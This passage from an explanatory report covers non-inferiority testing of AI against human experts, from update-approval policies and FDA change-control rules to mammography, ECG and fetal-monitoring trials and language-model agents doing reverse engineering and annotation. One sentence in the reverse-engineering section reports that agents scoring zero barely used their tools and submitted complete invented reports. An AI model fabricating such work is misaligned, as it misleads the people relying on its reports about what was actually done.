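| BAC | 77.8% | 79.9% | 75.3% |
| BABR | 77.7% | 79.9% | 75.7% |
| Never update | 78.8% | 69.7% | 68.2% |

In the first simulation, the developer's updates alternately lost a little sensitivity and a little specificity, as in the example above. Reset approved about nine updates, and sensitivity and specificity each fell by 7 points. Under the policies that also compared updates with older versions, the loss was about 1 point.

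In the second, versions improved for 15 intervals and then alternated between periods of decline and improvement. Reset did best, ending 5 points ahead of Baseline. Baseline compared every new version with the weak first one, so almost any version could pass once the software had improved. A fixed comparator limits the total loss from the starting point, but it does not protect later gains.

The two cautious policies, BAC and BABR, approved improvements more slowly than the others when every new version was 4 points better on both measures. In another simulation, the developer retrained the software on a growing set of cases. Every policy that allowed updates reached a sensitivity of about 95%, but average sensitivity over the whole run was 82.5% with BAC or BABR, compared with 92.2% when every version was approved.

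BAC and BABR guarantee their error limits only if the patient population stays the same. To test this assumption, Feng, Emerson and Simon simulated performance that rose and fell over time, with new versions that were always worse on average. BAC still worked when the new versions were worse at every moment. When they were sometimes better, it approved some of them at the wrong time and ended with a sensitivity of 63%, compared with 77% for never updating. The researchers acknowledge that BAC and BABR cannot control errors indefinitely without giving up much of the benefit of updates. They suggest that a regulator who wants both may need a partly automated process, such as a thorough expert review every couple of years with an automatic policy in between.

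Feng returned to the problem of changing populations in *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020). The policy in that paper uses incoming data to learn how readily to approve new versions. The software can also decline to make a prediction, which incurs a fixed penalty. In simulations, the policy learned to decline predictions when drops in performance were common and to approve improvements quickly when conditions were stable.

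### Why AI agents are exposed

An AI agent can change even more often than medical software. A supplier may replace the underlying language model several times a year and withdraw the old one, so the office cannot keep the agent it has. The office may also try dozens of combinations of models, instructions and tools, and each attempt is another chance for a worse agent to pass the test by luck.

The risk grows if the office uses the same claims every time. Suppose 20 candidates each have a true error rate of 12% and their mistakes are unrelated. On a set of 1,000 claims, the best of them will appear to be wrong on only about 10%. The office could choose that agent and conclude that it matched the caseworkers, although it was 2 points worse. Developers who adjust an agent after seeing its mistakes on those claims can make the bias larger.

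Experience with image recognition suggests that reuse does less harm than this calculation implies, partly because similar systems make similar mistakes. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected new test images for two benchmarks that researchers had used for years. Accuracy fell by 3–15 percentage points on one and 11–14 on the other, but the programs that did best on the old images also did best on the new ones. For the benefits office, comparing two agents on the same old claims is therefore safer than comparing an agent's score on those claims with a human error rate measured elsewhere.

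The last problem is that once the caseworkers have left or lost practice, the previous agent may be the only comparator available.

So far, though, new versions of leading AI models have mostly been better than the old ones. If the office's agent is wrong on 6% of claims and the caseworkers were wrong on 10%, comparing a new version with the current agent is a stricter test than comparing it with the caseworkers. This is why Reset did well in the simulations where versions generally improved.

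Replacing an agent with a cheaper one breaks this pattern. A supplier may switch to a smaller model, compress the existing one or limit its time on each claim, and then present the result as nearly as good. The next replacement is then compared with this weaker version. An office that gains 4 points from a better model and then accepts three cheaper replacements, each 2 points worse than the last, ends up 2 points worse than where it began, even though each replacement could pass a test with a 3-point margin.

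A newer model can also be worse at a particular task. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) asked two versions of GPT-4 whether the same numbers were prime. The March 2023 version answered 84% correctly and the June version 51%, partly because the June version was less likely to reason step by step when asked to. Those models are long out of date, but an office should still use its own claims to test each update rather than rely on general improvement.

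### Rules for changing medical AI

In December 2022, Congress passed a provision allowing the kind of advance plan that the FDA proposed in 2019. A company can now submit a *predetermined change control plan* with its application for a medical device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make the changes it describes without a new application. In its guidance on plans for AI devices, finalised in December 2024, the FDA asks companies to describe the changes, provide a protocol for developing and testing them, and assess their effects. The assessment should compare the device after each change with the unmodified device and consider the combined effect of all the changes, which guards against biocreep.

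A second safeguard in the law limits which devices can be used for comparison. Most medical devices that need FDA clearance before sale reach the American market through the *510(k)* process, in which a company shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, called the predicate. The predicate may itself have entered the market by comparison with an earlier device. Under the 2022 law, only the version that the FDA cleared or approved can serve as a predicate, not a version later changed under a plan. The chain of comparisons can still grow if the company obtains a separate clearance for the changed device.

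Chains of clearances can become long. Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg (2013), in *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant*, traced an artificial hip through 95 earlier devices over more than five decades. The manufacturer had recalled the hip in 2010 because too many patients needed further surgery. The researchers chose a device that had failed, so the case shows that the process can permit such a failure, but not how often failures occur.

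AI medical devices have such chains of comparisons too. Muehlematter, Bluethgen and Vokinger (2023) studied AI devices that the FDA cleared between 2019 and 2021 and found that more than a third descended from devices without AI. In radiology, the AI's task often changed from one device to the next. A comparison with a predecessor is weak evidence of accuracy if the predecessor did a different job.

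Heart devices raise a similar concern. *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins*, a review of cardiology trials, found that many trials of stents and artificial valves tested devices with no clear advantage to make up for a possible loss of effectiveness. Some used margins that allowed more than 1.5 times as many bad outcomes. The review warns that testing each generation only against the one before could lead to biocreep, in which small losses add up over generations.

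### How to limit the total loss

The office should keep the original comparator and test every version against the caseworkers' 10%. The first agent in the table can then pass, but the second is 4 points worse than the staff and should fail the 3-point test. The FDA's guidance on non-inferiority trials, which calls for a comparator with a well-defined effect, supports this approach. *A victim of its own progress*, a paper on migraine drugs, recommends basing margins partly on the placebo-controlled trials of the original comparator.

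An office can do this after its caseworkers have left if it has kept their decisions on a set of carefully reviewed claims, but those claims become outdated. To protect later gains, the office should also compare each new version with the best earlier agent. This is similar to the 2015 simulation study's advice to use the best available treatment as the comparator.

The office could decide that no series of updates may bring the agent more than 3 points below the staff. If it divided that limit among five updates, each would have a margin of 0.6 points, and testing an equally good version would take about 52,500 claims per group. Comparing the agent directly with the staff at a 3-point margin is a better way to enforce the limit, because it takes about 2,100 claims per group and avoids adding up five uncertain estimates.

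A rule that each new agent must be better in some way stops changes that bring no benefit, but the simulations show that this rule alone does not stop biocreep. If lower cost counts as an improvement, every cheaper agent qualifies. The office should require the improvement to be in the quality of decisions, and compare each new agent with every version it has approved.

*The DURATIONS randomised trial design* describes a way to find how far doctors can shorten a course of treatment. Researchers test many durations in one trial instead of comparing each with the last one to pass. This avoids biocreep, in which small losses add up over successive comparisons. An office can do the same by running all its available agents on the same new claims, which adds little expense beyond the review. This requires the supplier to keep the old versions available.

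Testing on new claims removes the advantage of having seen the test, but new claims are scarce. The 2,000 claims a year that the office might reserve for people are roughly enough for one unpaired comparison with a 3-point margin, so the office cannot compare monthly updates with people this way. A workable schedule is one full comparison with people each year and comparisons between agents in the months between. For the comparisons between agents, reviewers need to check only the claims on which the agents disagree.

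Statistical corrections can make some reuse acceptable. *Sequential Algorithmic Modification with Test Data Reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022) describes methods for testing a series of changes on the same data. The methods account for the similar mistakes that successive versions make, so they approve more good changes than a simple Bonferroni correction while still limiting bad approvals. They work only if the office counts every version that it or the supplier has tried on those claims, including the ones that failed. For the annual comparison, it is safer to use a batch of claims that the supplier has never seen, which the office can release for development after the test.

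## What have comparisons of AI with clinicians found?

The most explicit non-inferiority tests of AI against skilled people are in medicine, and the largest of these are in breast screening. Britain's health service invites women aged 50 to 70 for a mammogram (a breast X-ray) every three years. Two people read each mammogram and say whether to *recall* the woman for more tests. If they disagree, a panel decides in a step called *arbitration*. Some centres also arbitrate when both readers want a recall. An AI program can be compared with one reader or with the whole process. Two British papers from March 2026 made these comparisons with the same Google program and got very different results.

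### The program against one reader

Kelly and colleagues, many of whom work at Google, studied 115,973 women who had attended five screening services in 2015 and 2016. The AI program's sensitivity and specificity both had to come within 5 percentage points of those of the first reader's original decisions.

The reference standard was any breast cancer diagnosed within 39 months. Of the 2,001 cancers, the services found 876 at the first screening and 789 at the next one three years later. The other 336 were *interval cancers*, which are diagnosed between screenings. The AI and the clinicians each missed about half of the cancers because no reader could have seen all of them in the first mammogram.

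| | First reader | Program |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 43.7% | 54.1% |
| Specificity | 95.2% | 94.3% |
| Women recalled | 5.5% | 6.5% |
| Cancers flagged per 1,000 women | 7.54 | 9.33 |

The program was superior on sensitivity and non-inferior on specificity. The long follow-up matters because the original readers decided who had further tests. If the researchers had counted only the cancers found at that screening, they could not have credited the program with detecting a cancer that both readers had missed.

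But the long follow-up may also overstate how well the program detects cancer. It flagged a quarter of the interval cancers and a quarter of those found at the next screening, far more than expected by chance from a program that recalled 6.5% of women. However, it marked the exact spot where the cancer later appeared in only 58% of the flagged interval cancers and 53% of the flagged next-screening cancers. Some of the other flags may have been correct by chance, and a doctor following those marks would have looked in the wrong place.

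The result supports the claim that the program reads mammograms at least as well as one British reader. It gives weaker support for letting the program decide alone, because a single reader in Britain does not make the final decision for every woman. Kelly and colleagues report that the program was also non-inferior to the final human decision. However, the program acting alone would have recalled about 60% more women than the screening services, which recalled 4.0%. It could still pass the non-inferiority test because the 5-percentage-point margin on specificity was larger than the services' entire recall rate.

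The researchers then ran the program at 12 London sites in 2023, on 9,266 women, without letting it affect their care. They had set its threshold using the older data. In the first weeks it recalled 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. Screening found no cancer in more than 99% of these women, so the gaps of 7 or more points are almost entirely a loss of specificity. A program that had passed a non-inferiority test with a 5-point margin on the old mammograms would probably have failed the same test on the new ones.

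The team raised the threshold, and the gap shrank to 2 points at the first service and 5.3 at the second. The program ranked mammograms by risk about as well as before, so the problem was the threshold. One likely cause was a change of X-ray machine. In the older data, a newer machine from the same manufacturer had raised the program's recall rate from 6.3% to 10.9%.

### The program in the second reader's place

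The companion paper, *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, tested the way a hospital would be more likely to use the program. Using data from 45,602 women at two London centres, it compared the original two readers' decisions with an arm in which the program replaced the second reader. The researchers then recruited 22 readers, who worked in pairs to arbitrate the 8,732 cases that needed it across both arms, under each centre's usual rules.

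| | Two people | One person and the program |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity before arbitration | 55.7% | 65.4% |
| Sensitivity after arbitration | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Specificity before arbitration | 91.3% | 88.2% |
| Specificity after arbitration | 96.5% | 96.8% |

The "before" rows count a woman as recalled if either reader wanted her recalled. Before arbitration, the program raised sensitivity by nearly 10 points. After arbitration, the gain was 1.2 points, with an interval from −0.7 to 3.2. Kelly and colleagues had estimated from the readings alone that replacing the second reader would increase the number of cancers found by 17.7%. Once people arbitrated, the detection rates were 7.8 and 7.6 per 1,000 women, which were not significantly different.

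Most of the gain disappeared because the arbitrators overruled the program on 93 women who did have cancer. In 52 of them, the cancer was found only at the next screening. The arbitrators had some reason for doubt, because the program had pointed to the wrong place in 36 of the 84 cases where experts had marked the cancer's true location. In another 24, the program had marked only the cancer, and the arbitrators still overruled it. They also removed thousands of false alarms, so specificity was slightly higher with the program than without it.

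The arbitrators may have been less cautious than they are in the clinic, because their decisions in the study affected no patients. In the arm with two human readers, they dismissed about 26 of the 352 cancers that the clinics had found at the original screening. The same arbitrators judged cases in both arms, so the comparison between the arms is more reliable than either arm's figure alone.

The paper supports replacing the second reader, but not the first reader or the panel. The program could not process about 9% of mammograms, which would still need two human readers. Overall, human readings fell by 46%, while arbitrations rose by 53%. The margin was generous, but the finding would hold with one as small as 0.7 points of sensitivity, because the interval rules out a larger loss.

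### The Swedish randomised trial

Unlike the two British studies, the MASAI trial in Sweden let an AI program affect patients' care. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard reading by two radiologists or to reading supported by a program called Transpara. The program scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and highlighted suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

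The program replaced the second reading of low-scoring mammograms, but a radiologist still read every mammogram. Jessie Gommers, the first author of the final report, told ecancer that the study does not support replacing health professionals with AI (*AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*, 2026).

*Augmentation or erosion?* summarises the trial's interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, which found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with the program and 5.1 without, a difference just short of significance. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* gives later figures of 6.4 with the program and 5.0 without, a significant increase of 29%. It also reports that radiologists had 44% less reading to do and that false alarms did not rise significantly.

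Finding more cancers at screening is not proof of better screening, because some of them might never have caused harm. The main outcome was therefore the number of interval cancers over the next two years. These are the cancers that screening failed to catch in time, and they are often aggressive. Gommers, Hernstrom and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, reported the result:

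| | With the program | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The ratio of the two interval cancer rates was 0.88, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end was just below the margin of 1.20, so the program's arm passed. With a margin of 1.15, the result would have been inconclusive. The data are compatible with anything from about 60 fewer to about 32 more interval cancers per 100,000 women.

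The ecancer report describes a 12% reduction in cancers diagnosed in the years after screening. The trial observed a reduction of that size, but the confidence interval includes an 18% increase, so the trial established only that these cancers did not rise by 20% or more.

The gain in sensitivity is significant but harder to interpret. Sensitivity here is the share of all cancers (those found at screening plus interval cancers) that screening found. Even if interval cancers had stayed at 93, the 338 cancers found in the program's arm would have raised sensitivity to 78.4%, which accounts for about two-thirds of the observed gain. The program's arm found 76 more cancers at screening but had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the other extra cancers would perhaps have surfaced only after more than two years, and some might never have surfaced. The European panel viewed the extra detection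 favourably because most of the extra cancers were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Results from later screening rounds should help to settle this.

MASAI is the strongest of these studies because it assigned women at random, compared both ways of working at the same time and measured patient outcomes. It was limited to one country, one type of X-ray machine and experienced radiologists. The product has also changed since the trial. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* found that the trial's version, 1.7, gave the top score to 87.1% of cancers found at screening, while version 2.1 gave it to 93.5%. The newer version looks better, but the trial did not test it.

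Yao and Chae (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, describe a retrospective Norwegian study of 30,724 examinations in which a radiologist would have read only those that a program ranked as high-risk. Human reading would have fallen by about 70%, and the scheme would have missed 2.7% of the cancers found at screening. This scheme comes much closer to replacement than MASAI did, but it was not used to decide any patient's care. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of work published from 2015 to 2025, concludes that the evidence needed for AI to replace the radiologist does not yet exist. The final MASAI result is more recent but does not change that conclusion, because the trial kept a radiologist on every case.

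### Heart traces in an emergency department

*Real-Time Integration of an AI-Based ECG Interpretation System in the Emergency Department* reports a study of 1,524 patients in Busan, South Korea. The emergency department showed doctors the AI system's reading of each ECG only on alternate days.

The non-inferiority test used only 118 traces from the days when the program's output was hidden. A panel of experts who saw only the traces had judged that 60 of them showed a type of major heart attack that needs urgent treatment.

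| | Doctors | Program |
|---|---|---|
| Heart attacks caught, of 60 | 41 (68.3%) | 58 (96.7%) |
| Other patients cleared, of 58 | 49 (84.5%) | 44 (75.9%) |

The program met the non-inferiority criterion for sensitivity. It trailed by 8.6 points on specificity and, according to the text, did not meet the 5-point margin, but the accompanying table labels the specificity result "Confirmed".

The paper's confidence intervals and p-values are also inconsistent with its published counts. The counts limit how many traces the program and the doctors could have classified differently, and so limit the possible intervals. The lower end of the interval for specificity must be between −16 and −25 points, but the paper gives −10.7. For sensitivity, it must be about 15 points in the program's favour, but the paper gives −2.5. The conclusions in the text still hold after these corrections.

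The program may still read traces better than the doctors. Its sensitivity and specificity add up to 172.6%, compared with 152.8% for the doctors, so with a higher threshold it might have beaten them on both. But the panel's standard favoured the program, because the panel and the program judged only the trace, while the doctors were assessing a patient. The study's 118 traces from one hospital are not enough to settle the question.

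The other part compared days with and without the program on display. The average time from arrival to the procedure that reopens the artery was 47 minutes without the program and 40 with it. Doctors made every decision on both kinds of day, so this is evidence about assisting doctors, not replacing them. It is weak evidence even for that, because the department did not assign patients at random and the two groups differed. For example, 63% of the patients on days without the program were women, against 48% on the other days. The researchers, who work at Korean colleges and a Busan hospital and not for the program's maker, advise against treating the results as a case for replacing doctors.

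### Labelling babies' heartbeats

Pardasani and colleagues compared a GE HealthCare program with nurses, using a 15-point margin. All six authors list GE HealthCare or the consultancy Boston Strategic Partners as their employer. Ten nurses labelled 80 traces each, and the program labelled all 800. Panels of three expert nurses saw the two sets of labels side by side, without knowing which came from the program, and could accept one, both or neither.

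| Label | Nurses' lead, in points | 95% interval | Passes at 15 | Passes at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variability of heart rate | −1.8 | −4.1 to 0.6 | Yes | Yes |
| Accelerations | 3.0 | 0.7 to 5.3 | Yes | Yes |
| Baseline heart rate | 3.4 | −1.5 to 8.3 | Yes | Yes |
| Decelerations | 7.1 | 3.7 to 10.6 | Yes | No |
| Contraction frequency | 8.3 | 3.6 to 12.9 | Yes | No |
| Type of deceleration | 9.1 | 5.4 to 12.9 | Yes | No |
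| Contraction duration | 22.1 | 17.4 to 26.9 | No | No |

The program was significantly worse than the nurses on five of the seven labels, yet it counts as non-inferior on four of those five. With a 5-point margin, it would have been non-inferior only on variability.

The overall score does not show that the program was worse than the nurses at detecting decelerations, which can be a sign of distress. Of the 152 traces with a deceleration, the nurses missed 14 and the program missed 39. This 16.5-point gap in sensitivity is larger than even the 15-point margin, but sensitivity was only an exploratory measure in this study.

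After the program failed on contraction duration, the researchers repeated that analysis with a tolerance of 20 seconds. They argued that people reading a printed grid can easily be off by one small square at each end of a contraction. The gap fell to 13.75 points, but the interval still reached 17.6, so the program failed again. Because they chose the tolerance after seeing the first result, a pass would have been weak evidence of non-inferiority.

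The panels accepted neither label for contraction duration in 330 of the 800 traces. Expert nurses rejected the work of other trained nurses so often that the measure may be too noisy to tell good labelling from bad. The paper concludes that the study demonstrated non-inferiority, but this leaves out the label that failed. Its practical recommendation is more modest: the program should support nurses at the bedside, not replace them.

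### Language models and the JAMA dispute

Most of the best-known studies of language models in medicine have looked for a difference in the model's favour, and many found a large one. These studies have not used non-inferiority margins. In August 2026 Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla drew on such studies in the medical journal JAMA to argue that, for some medical tasks, AI working alone may soon give better care than doctors, whether or not the doctors use AI. They expect it to be ready for some real workflows by 2030.

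Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) and epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) describe the main evidence. The table also includes the study of urgent-care visits that Emanuel and Baker-Butler later cited in their defence.

| AI system | Cases | Comparator | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMIE (Google) | 159 simulated consultations | Physicians | Judges rated its questioning about symptoms favourably in 97% of cases, against 50% |
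| o3 (OpenAI) | 377 published difficult cases | 20 physicians, on 302 of the cases | Correct diagnosis ranked first in 60%, against 15.9% |
| Diagnostic Orchestrator (Microsoft) | 56 difficult cases | Physicians without colleagues, books or internet | About four times as many correct diagnoses |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | A few written cases | Physicians using GPT-4 | Median reasoning score of 92%, against 76% |
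| Voice-based insulin adviser | Patients with type 2 diabetes | Usual care by physicians | Best dose in a median of 15 days, against more than 56 |
| Urgent-care system | 461 real online visits | Physicians who could see its advice | Judges rated its treatment advice higher |

Only the insulin trial had an AI system direct the treatment of real patients. It was randomised and found a large effect, so it could show that the AI was better at this task without a non-inferiority margin. But it had only 16 patients in each group, and adjusting one drug is a narrow task. In the urgent-care study, physicians treated real patients, and judges later compared the AI's advice with the physicians'. The other four studies tested whether a model could reason about a case that someone else had written, or talk to an actor.

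The JAMA essay acknowledges that most of its evidence is simulated. It also argues that the models in these studies are out of date and that newer ones do better. That is a fair point about reasoning ability, but it does not answer an objection from the physician Robert Wachter. He accepts that AI will often beat doctors when it receives a curated set of facts, but he doubts that patients will supply those facts, because they usually don't know which details matter.

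Wachter pointed to an Oxford study in which ordinary people described medical scenarios to AI models. The models diagnosed much less accurately than when they were given the written case. In a reply included in Wachter's *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (2026), Emanuel and Baker-Butler object that the participants were passing on someone else's symptoms, not their own. One described the worst headache of a patient's life as a "bad headache". Someone in real pain would probably report it better. This objection weakens the Oxford result, but it does not show that patients volunteer facts they think unimportant.

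Their stronger reply is the urgent-care study, in which the AI gathered the information from patients itself. Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* points out that the complaints were simple, mainly respiratory and urinary, and that the judges knew which advice came from the AI. It also notes that in 21% of cases the system was not confident enough to give any advice. Doctors would still have to treat those patients, so the study describes an AI that shares the work with doctors rather than replacing them.

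Patient outcomes are largely missing from the dispute. Sumant Ranji, in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, compares the evidence with earlier efforts to improve hospitals, where better scores on individual steps often failed to make patients healthier. He cites a randomised trial in Kenyan clinics in which a language model helped staff document diagnoses and treatment plans better but did not change how often treatment failed. The model assisted staff rather than replaced them, and the null result leaves open whether better documentation improves patients' health.

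The essay argues that a doctor who checks a superior AI makes its decisions worse. It bases this partly on a review of 106 experiments, in which combining people with AI improved results when the people were better than the AI and worsened them when the AI was better. The British arbitrators partly fit this pattern, since they dismissed cancers that the program had caught, but they also dismissed most of its false alarms. The essay makes an exception for radiology, the field with the most rigorous tests, on the grounds that AI alone has not reliably beaten radiologists.

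Critics have also objected to the authors' financial interests. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an AI company that provides primary care, and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI. The Medical Republic's *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI* adds that Emanuel is a partner at an investment firm with healthcare holdings. Vinay Prasad, who finds the central claim plausible, replies that most JAMA essays come from people who profit from what they recommend. These interests are a reason to check the evidence, which has visible gaps regardless of who wrote the essay.

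A separate objection does not depend on how well AI performs in trials. *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (UVA Research News, 2026) reports an argument by two physicians, Parsons and Rodman, that people must remain accountable for treatment decisions however accurate AI becomes, because someone has to weigh a patient's circumstances and take responsibility for the outcome.

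### Third arms, concurrent readers and patient outcomes

The five studies that set a margin differ most in when the people worked and in whether anyone followed the patients.

| Study | When the people made their decisions | Third arm | Outcomes for patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| British program alone | Years earlier, in daily work | None | Later cancers, but the program affected nobody's care |
| British second reader | Readers years earlier; arbitrators in the study | None | Later cancers, but the program affected nobody's care |
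| MASAI | During the trial, in daily work | None | Interval cancers after each way of reading |
| Heart traces | During the study, in daily work | None | Recorded only for the comparison of days |
| Babies' heartbeats | In the study, on old traces | None | None |

Only MASAI both had people working at the same time as the AI and measured how its use affected patients. The conclusion can depend on where the human decisions come from. *ESR Essentials*, recommendations from European breast radiologists, cites a review in which AI clearly outperformed radiologists in specially arranged reading studies but only matched them when the comparison used their past decisions in ordinary screening.

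None of the five had a third arm, although a useful one was feasible. For a program that replaces the second reader, the equivalent of a placebo is no second reader. At the five British services, the first reader alone caught 43% of invasive cancers, and the final decision after both readers and arbitration caught 46%. The second reading and arbitration also cut recalls from 5.5% to 4.0% of women. Dropping both steps would therefore lower sensitivity by about 3 points and specificity by perhaps 2, though first readers might read differently if they knew that nobody would follow them. Both losses fit inside a 5-point margin, so having no second reader could pass as non-inferior. The British second-reader result avoids this problem because its interval excludes a loss of 3 points.

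The same question applies to MASAI. A third group of women, whose mammograms were read by one radiologist without the program, would have shown how many interval cancers the second reading prevents. If it prevents few, one radiologist alone might also have met the trial's 20% margin, and the AI would have contributed little to the result. The extra cancers found at screening suggest that the program contributed something, but the trial's main outcome cannot separate its contribution from that of the radiologist who read every mammogram.

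## What have comparisons of language-model agents with people found?

The programs that read mammograms and heart traces gave short answers that researchers could check against a diagnosis. A language-model agent works through many steps and often produces a report, a spreadsheet or code. Evaluators must decide how to score that work before comparing it with a person's, and that decision limits what they can claim.

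### Reverse engineering

Reverse engineering means working out what a program does from its compiled file, without the source code. Security analysts do it with malware. In *Humans vs. Machines*, nine language models analysed two small programs that 48 people had already analysed in an earlier experiment. One program, RPC, creates passwords from the time of day, so an attacker can predict them. The other, Secrets, has a flaw that lets an attacker decrypt the administrator's file. For each program, a rubric lists seven things a good analysis should uncover, worth one point each. The models used the same analysis software as the people, and neither group could run the programs.

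Each model attempted each program five times. The human comparator was the ten best of the 48 people on that program, and the margin was 1 point.

| | RPC, of 7 | Secrets, of 7 | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten best people | 6.7 | 5.5 | |
| Middle 28 people | 4.2 | 3.3 | |
| Ten weakest people | 1.7 | 0.7 | |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 6.8 | 6.0 | Both |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6.6 | 6.0 | Both |
| Kimi K3 | 6.6 | 6.2 | Both |
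| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.2 | 3.2 | Neither |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6 | 2.2 | Neither |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.2 | 3.4 | Neither |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 0.0 | 2.4 | Neither |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.2 | 2.0 | Neither |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0 | 2.0 | Neither |

The three models that passed took about 11 minutes per program, while the best people took 75 minutes on RPC and 47 on Secrets.

The researchers' primary analysis pooled GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 2.5 Pro into a "frontier" group. On RPC the group scored 1.5 points below the best people, with a lower bound of −2.21, and failed the non-inferiority test. On Secrets it scored 0.43 points below them, with a bound of −0.92, and passed. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the oldest of the three, caused the failure, since the other two averaged 6.7 on RPC, the same as the best people. The individual results are more useful to someone choosing an agent, who will choose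 one model. The researchers corrected those results for the 18 tests they ran.

They used a one-sided 5% level, twice the 2.5% risk of a false pass that drug regulators accept. The three successful models would also have passed at 2.5%, because their largest corrected p-value was 0.024. The frontier group would not have passed on Secrets, because its p-value was 0.029 and the bound moves to about −1.02 at the stricter level.

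The researchers ranked people by their score divided by the time they took, then compared agents with the top ten on score alone. The ten may not be the highest scorers, because a fast analyst can displace a slower one with a higher score, and this helps the agents. But the ranking used the same attempt that supplied the scores, so it favoured people who happened to do well that day. Their average would probably fall on a second try, which makes the standard harder than it should be. Selection also makes the group look more uniform than it is, which narrows the confidence interval. On balance the standard seems demanding. All 48 people averaged 4.2 on RPC and 3.2 on Secrets, far below the three models that passed. But the 48 included novices, and the researchers say that a pass does not mean equivalence to professional reverse engineers in general.

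The non-inferiority margin was one point, or one of the seven items on the rubric, and the researchers chose it because strong analysts sometimes miss one. The weakest people scored 5.0 points below the best on RPC and 4.8 below on Secrets, so an agent one point worse than the best analysts would keep about four-fifths of their lead over the weakest. It would also keep more than half of their lead over the middle 28 people. The margin is therefore stricter than it first appears. Its weakness is that it counts all seven items equally, although finding a program's exploitable flaw matters more than describing its encryption.

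The test could detect a very bad agent, since the weakest people and six of the nine models scored far below the reference. In 12 of the 17 attempts that scored zero, the agent barely used the analysis software and then handed in a complete, invented report, so fluent writing alone did not earn marks. The test is less sensitive at the top of the scale, because the best people and the three successful models scored nearly full marks on RPC. The rubric could not have shown a larger human advantage there.

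GPT-5.1, a language model, graded the reports. Three people checked 200 of its verdicts on agents' reports and found 94.5% correct. Random mistakes at that rate would shrink every score gap by 11%, so an agent truly 1.1 points behind would appear 1 point behind. If GPT-5.1 instead wrongly accepted an extra 7% of items only in agents' reports, the agents' scores would rise by half a point.

The study used two programs, and the interval allows for differences between people and between an agent's attempts, but not between programs. It is doubtful that the result extends to larger software, because the successful agents worked very differently from people. On RPC, 82% of their moves jumped between parts of the code with no direct connection, against 7% for the best people, and they rarely looked at anything twice. This works when most of the program fits into the model's context window, the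 amount of text it can handle at once. The researchers measured 4,000 real programs and found that the complete code of 39% of Windows applications would not fit into a window of a million tokens. Both test programs and their source code were also public before some of the models' training ended, so the training data may have included them.

Whether a model passes also depends on its tools. Gemma 4 31B scored 3.2 on RPC when it had to request code piece by piece. When its prompt contained the whole program translated into readable code, it scored 6.8 and met the non-inferiority criterion.

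### The alternative annotator test

Many jobs have no known correct answers. People who label data for researchers, for instance by sorting messages or rating summaries, often disagree, and nobody can say who is right. Calderon and colleagues designed their test for such jobs, to check whether a model agrees with a group of people at least as well as a member of the group does.

1. At least three people label the same items, preferably 50 to 100 of them, and the model labels them too.
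2. The researcher sets one person aside and measures, for each item, how well that person's label matches the others' labels and how well the model's does.
3. The researcher calculates the share of items on which the model matches at least as well as the person, $\rho^f$, and the share on which the person matches at least as well as the model, $\rho^h$. Ties count towards both.
4. A one-sided test checks whether $\rho^f > \rho^h - \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the allowance for the model's lower cost.
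5. The researcher repeats this for every person and corrects for the number of tests.
6. The model passes if it wins against at least half of the people.

Step 4 is a non-inferiority test with $\varepsilon$ as the margin. Suppose three caseworkers and a model sort 100 letters by subject, and the researcher sets the first caseworker aside to compare with the model. The model and the first caseworker match the other two caseworkers equally well on 75 letters, the first caseworker matches them better on 15, and the model matches them better on 10. Then $\rho^f$ is 0.85 and $\rho^h$ is 0.90. The difference of 0.05 has a standard error of 0.05.

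The same labels can lead to a clear pass or a clear failure, depending on the allowance. With an allowance of 0.1, the model is only one standard error inside the limit, and the p-value is 0.16. With 0.15 the p-value is 0.024, and with 0.2 it is about 0.002. After the correction for multiple tests, with three people, a p-value of 0.024 counts as a win only if the other two p-values are no higher than about 0.027.

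Calderon and colleagues ran the test on ten existing sets of labels, using six models from the period of GPT-4o that newer models have since overtaken. They recommend an allowance of 0.2 for comparisons with experts, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for online workers. The table shows the results when the models received no examples.

| Task | People | Allowance | Models that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
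| Star ratings of restaurant reviews | 10 online workers | 0.1 | 6 of 6 |
| Opinions on aspects of a restaurant | 10 online workers | 0.1 | 5 of 6 |
| Relations between pairs of words | 8 online workers | 0.1 | 2 of 6 |
| Descriptions of abstract shapes | 50 online workers | 0.1 | 1 of 4 |
| Yes-or-no questions on climate articles | 4 trained workers | 0.15 | 5 of 6 |
| Quality of prompts | 13 trained workers | 0.15 | 2 of 6 |
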